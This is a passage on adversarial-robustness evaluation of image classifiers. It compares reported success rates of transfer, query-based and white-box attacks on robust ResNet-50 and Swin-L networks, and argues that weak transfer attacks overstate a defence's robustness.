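An attack can only find harmful changes that exist. If V is the share of photographs for which some change within ε fools the network, then every attack's success rate is at most V. The accuracy that a network keeps under an attack is therefore an upper bound on its real robustness, and the bound may be very loose. Here is how loose it is for two of the robust networks at ε = 4, in success rates from Djilani and colleagues:

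| Attack | What the attacker uses | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-DIM | a normal surrogate | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| MI-FGSM | a robust surrogate | not tested | 8.9% |
| SignFlip | up to 1,000 queries, labels only | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Square | up to 1,000 queries, with confidences | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack | the target's weights | 43.8% | 26.0% |

TI-DIM succeeds in 3% of its attacks on the ResNet-50. A direct attack succeeds about 16 times as often, so testing with TI-DIM alone would make the network look much more robust than it is.

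Estimates of IncRes-v2ens's robustness also fell over several years. Its accuracy under attack was 73% in the 2017 tests by Tramèr and colleagues, 22% under TI-DIM from four surrogates in 2019, and about 5% when the attacker had its weights. Although the tests used different images and perturbation limits, both transfer results were valid upper bounds on the network's worst-case accuracy but far too high as estimates of it.

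Weak transfer attacks can't distinguish a broken defence from a better one. At ε = 16, Tao and colleagues' MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 fooled the three defended networks on 15% to 23% of photographs, and the same attack from Wide ResNet-50-2 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 11%. From those numbers alone, the two defences look roughly alike.

It is still reasonable to care about transfer, because most deployed classifiers don't publish their weights and an attacker may have nothing better than a surrogate. Zhao and colleagues describe transferable images as a security concern for real-world systems, and included Google's image-labelling service among their targets. On this view, the drop in MI-FGSM's success from 57.8% to 1.7% with adversarial training is what matters to a company running such a service, while the 43.8% under AutoAttack applies to an attacker it will probably never face. Djilani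 and colleagues themselves suggest that adversarial training can be a highly effective baseline for systems that people reach through an API.

The disagreement is about whether attackers are limited to the attacks the defender tried, which seems doubtful. Choosing a robust surrogate requires no access to the target, and on Swin-L it worked as well as 1,000 queries that returned confidences. Researchers also keep developing new attacks, such as OPS and DRA. Weights can become available too, sometimes because the defenders release them, as happened with IncRes-v2ens during the 2017 competition. The white-box figure is pessimistic for a service that keeps its weights secret and limits queries, but it doesn't depend on guessing which attacks will be developed next.

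AutoAttack and transfer attacks can also rank defences differently, and the ranking under transfer attacks can depend on the surrogate. The mixture of a robust and a normal network had the lowest AutoAttack success rate of the nine robust targets, 25.5%. But MI-FGSM from a normal surrogate fooled the mixture about four times as often as it fooled the purely robust Swin-L, presumably because half of the mixture resembles the surrogate. With a robust surrogate, the mixture was slightly harder to fool than Swin-L.

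Transfer attacks are still useful to someone who has the weights, because they can reveal gradient masking, as they did in the Inception v3 trained with single-step adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues tested nine robust networks at ε = 4, and no transferred attack came close to AutoAttack's success rate, even from a robust surrogate, so these networks show no sign of gradient masking by this check.
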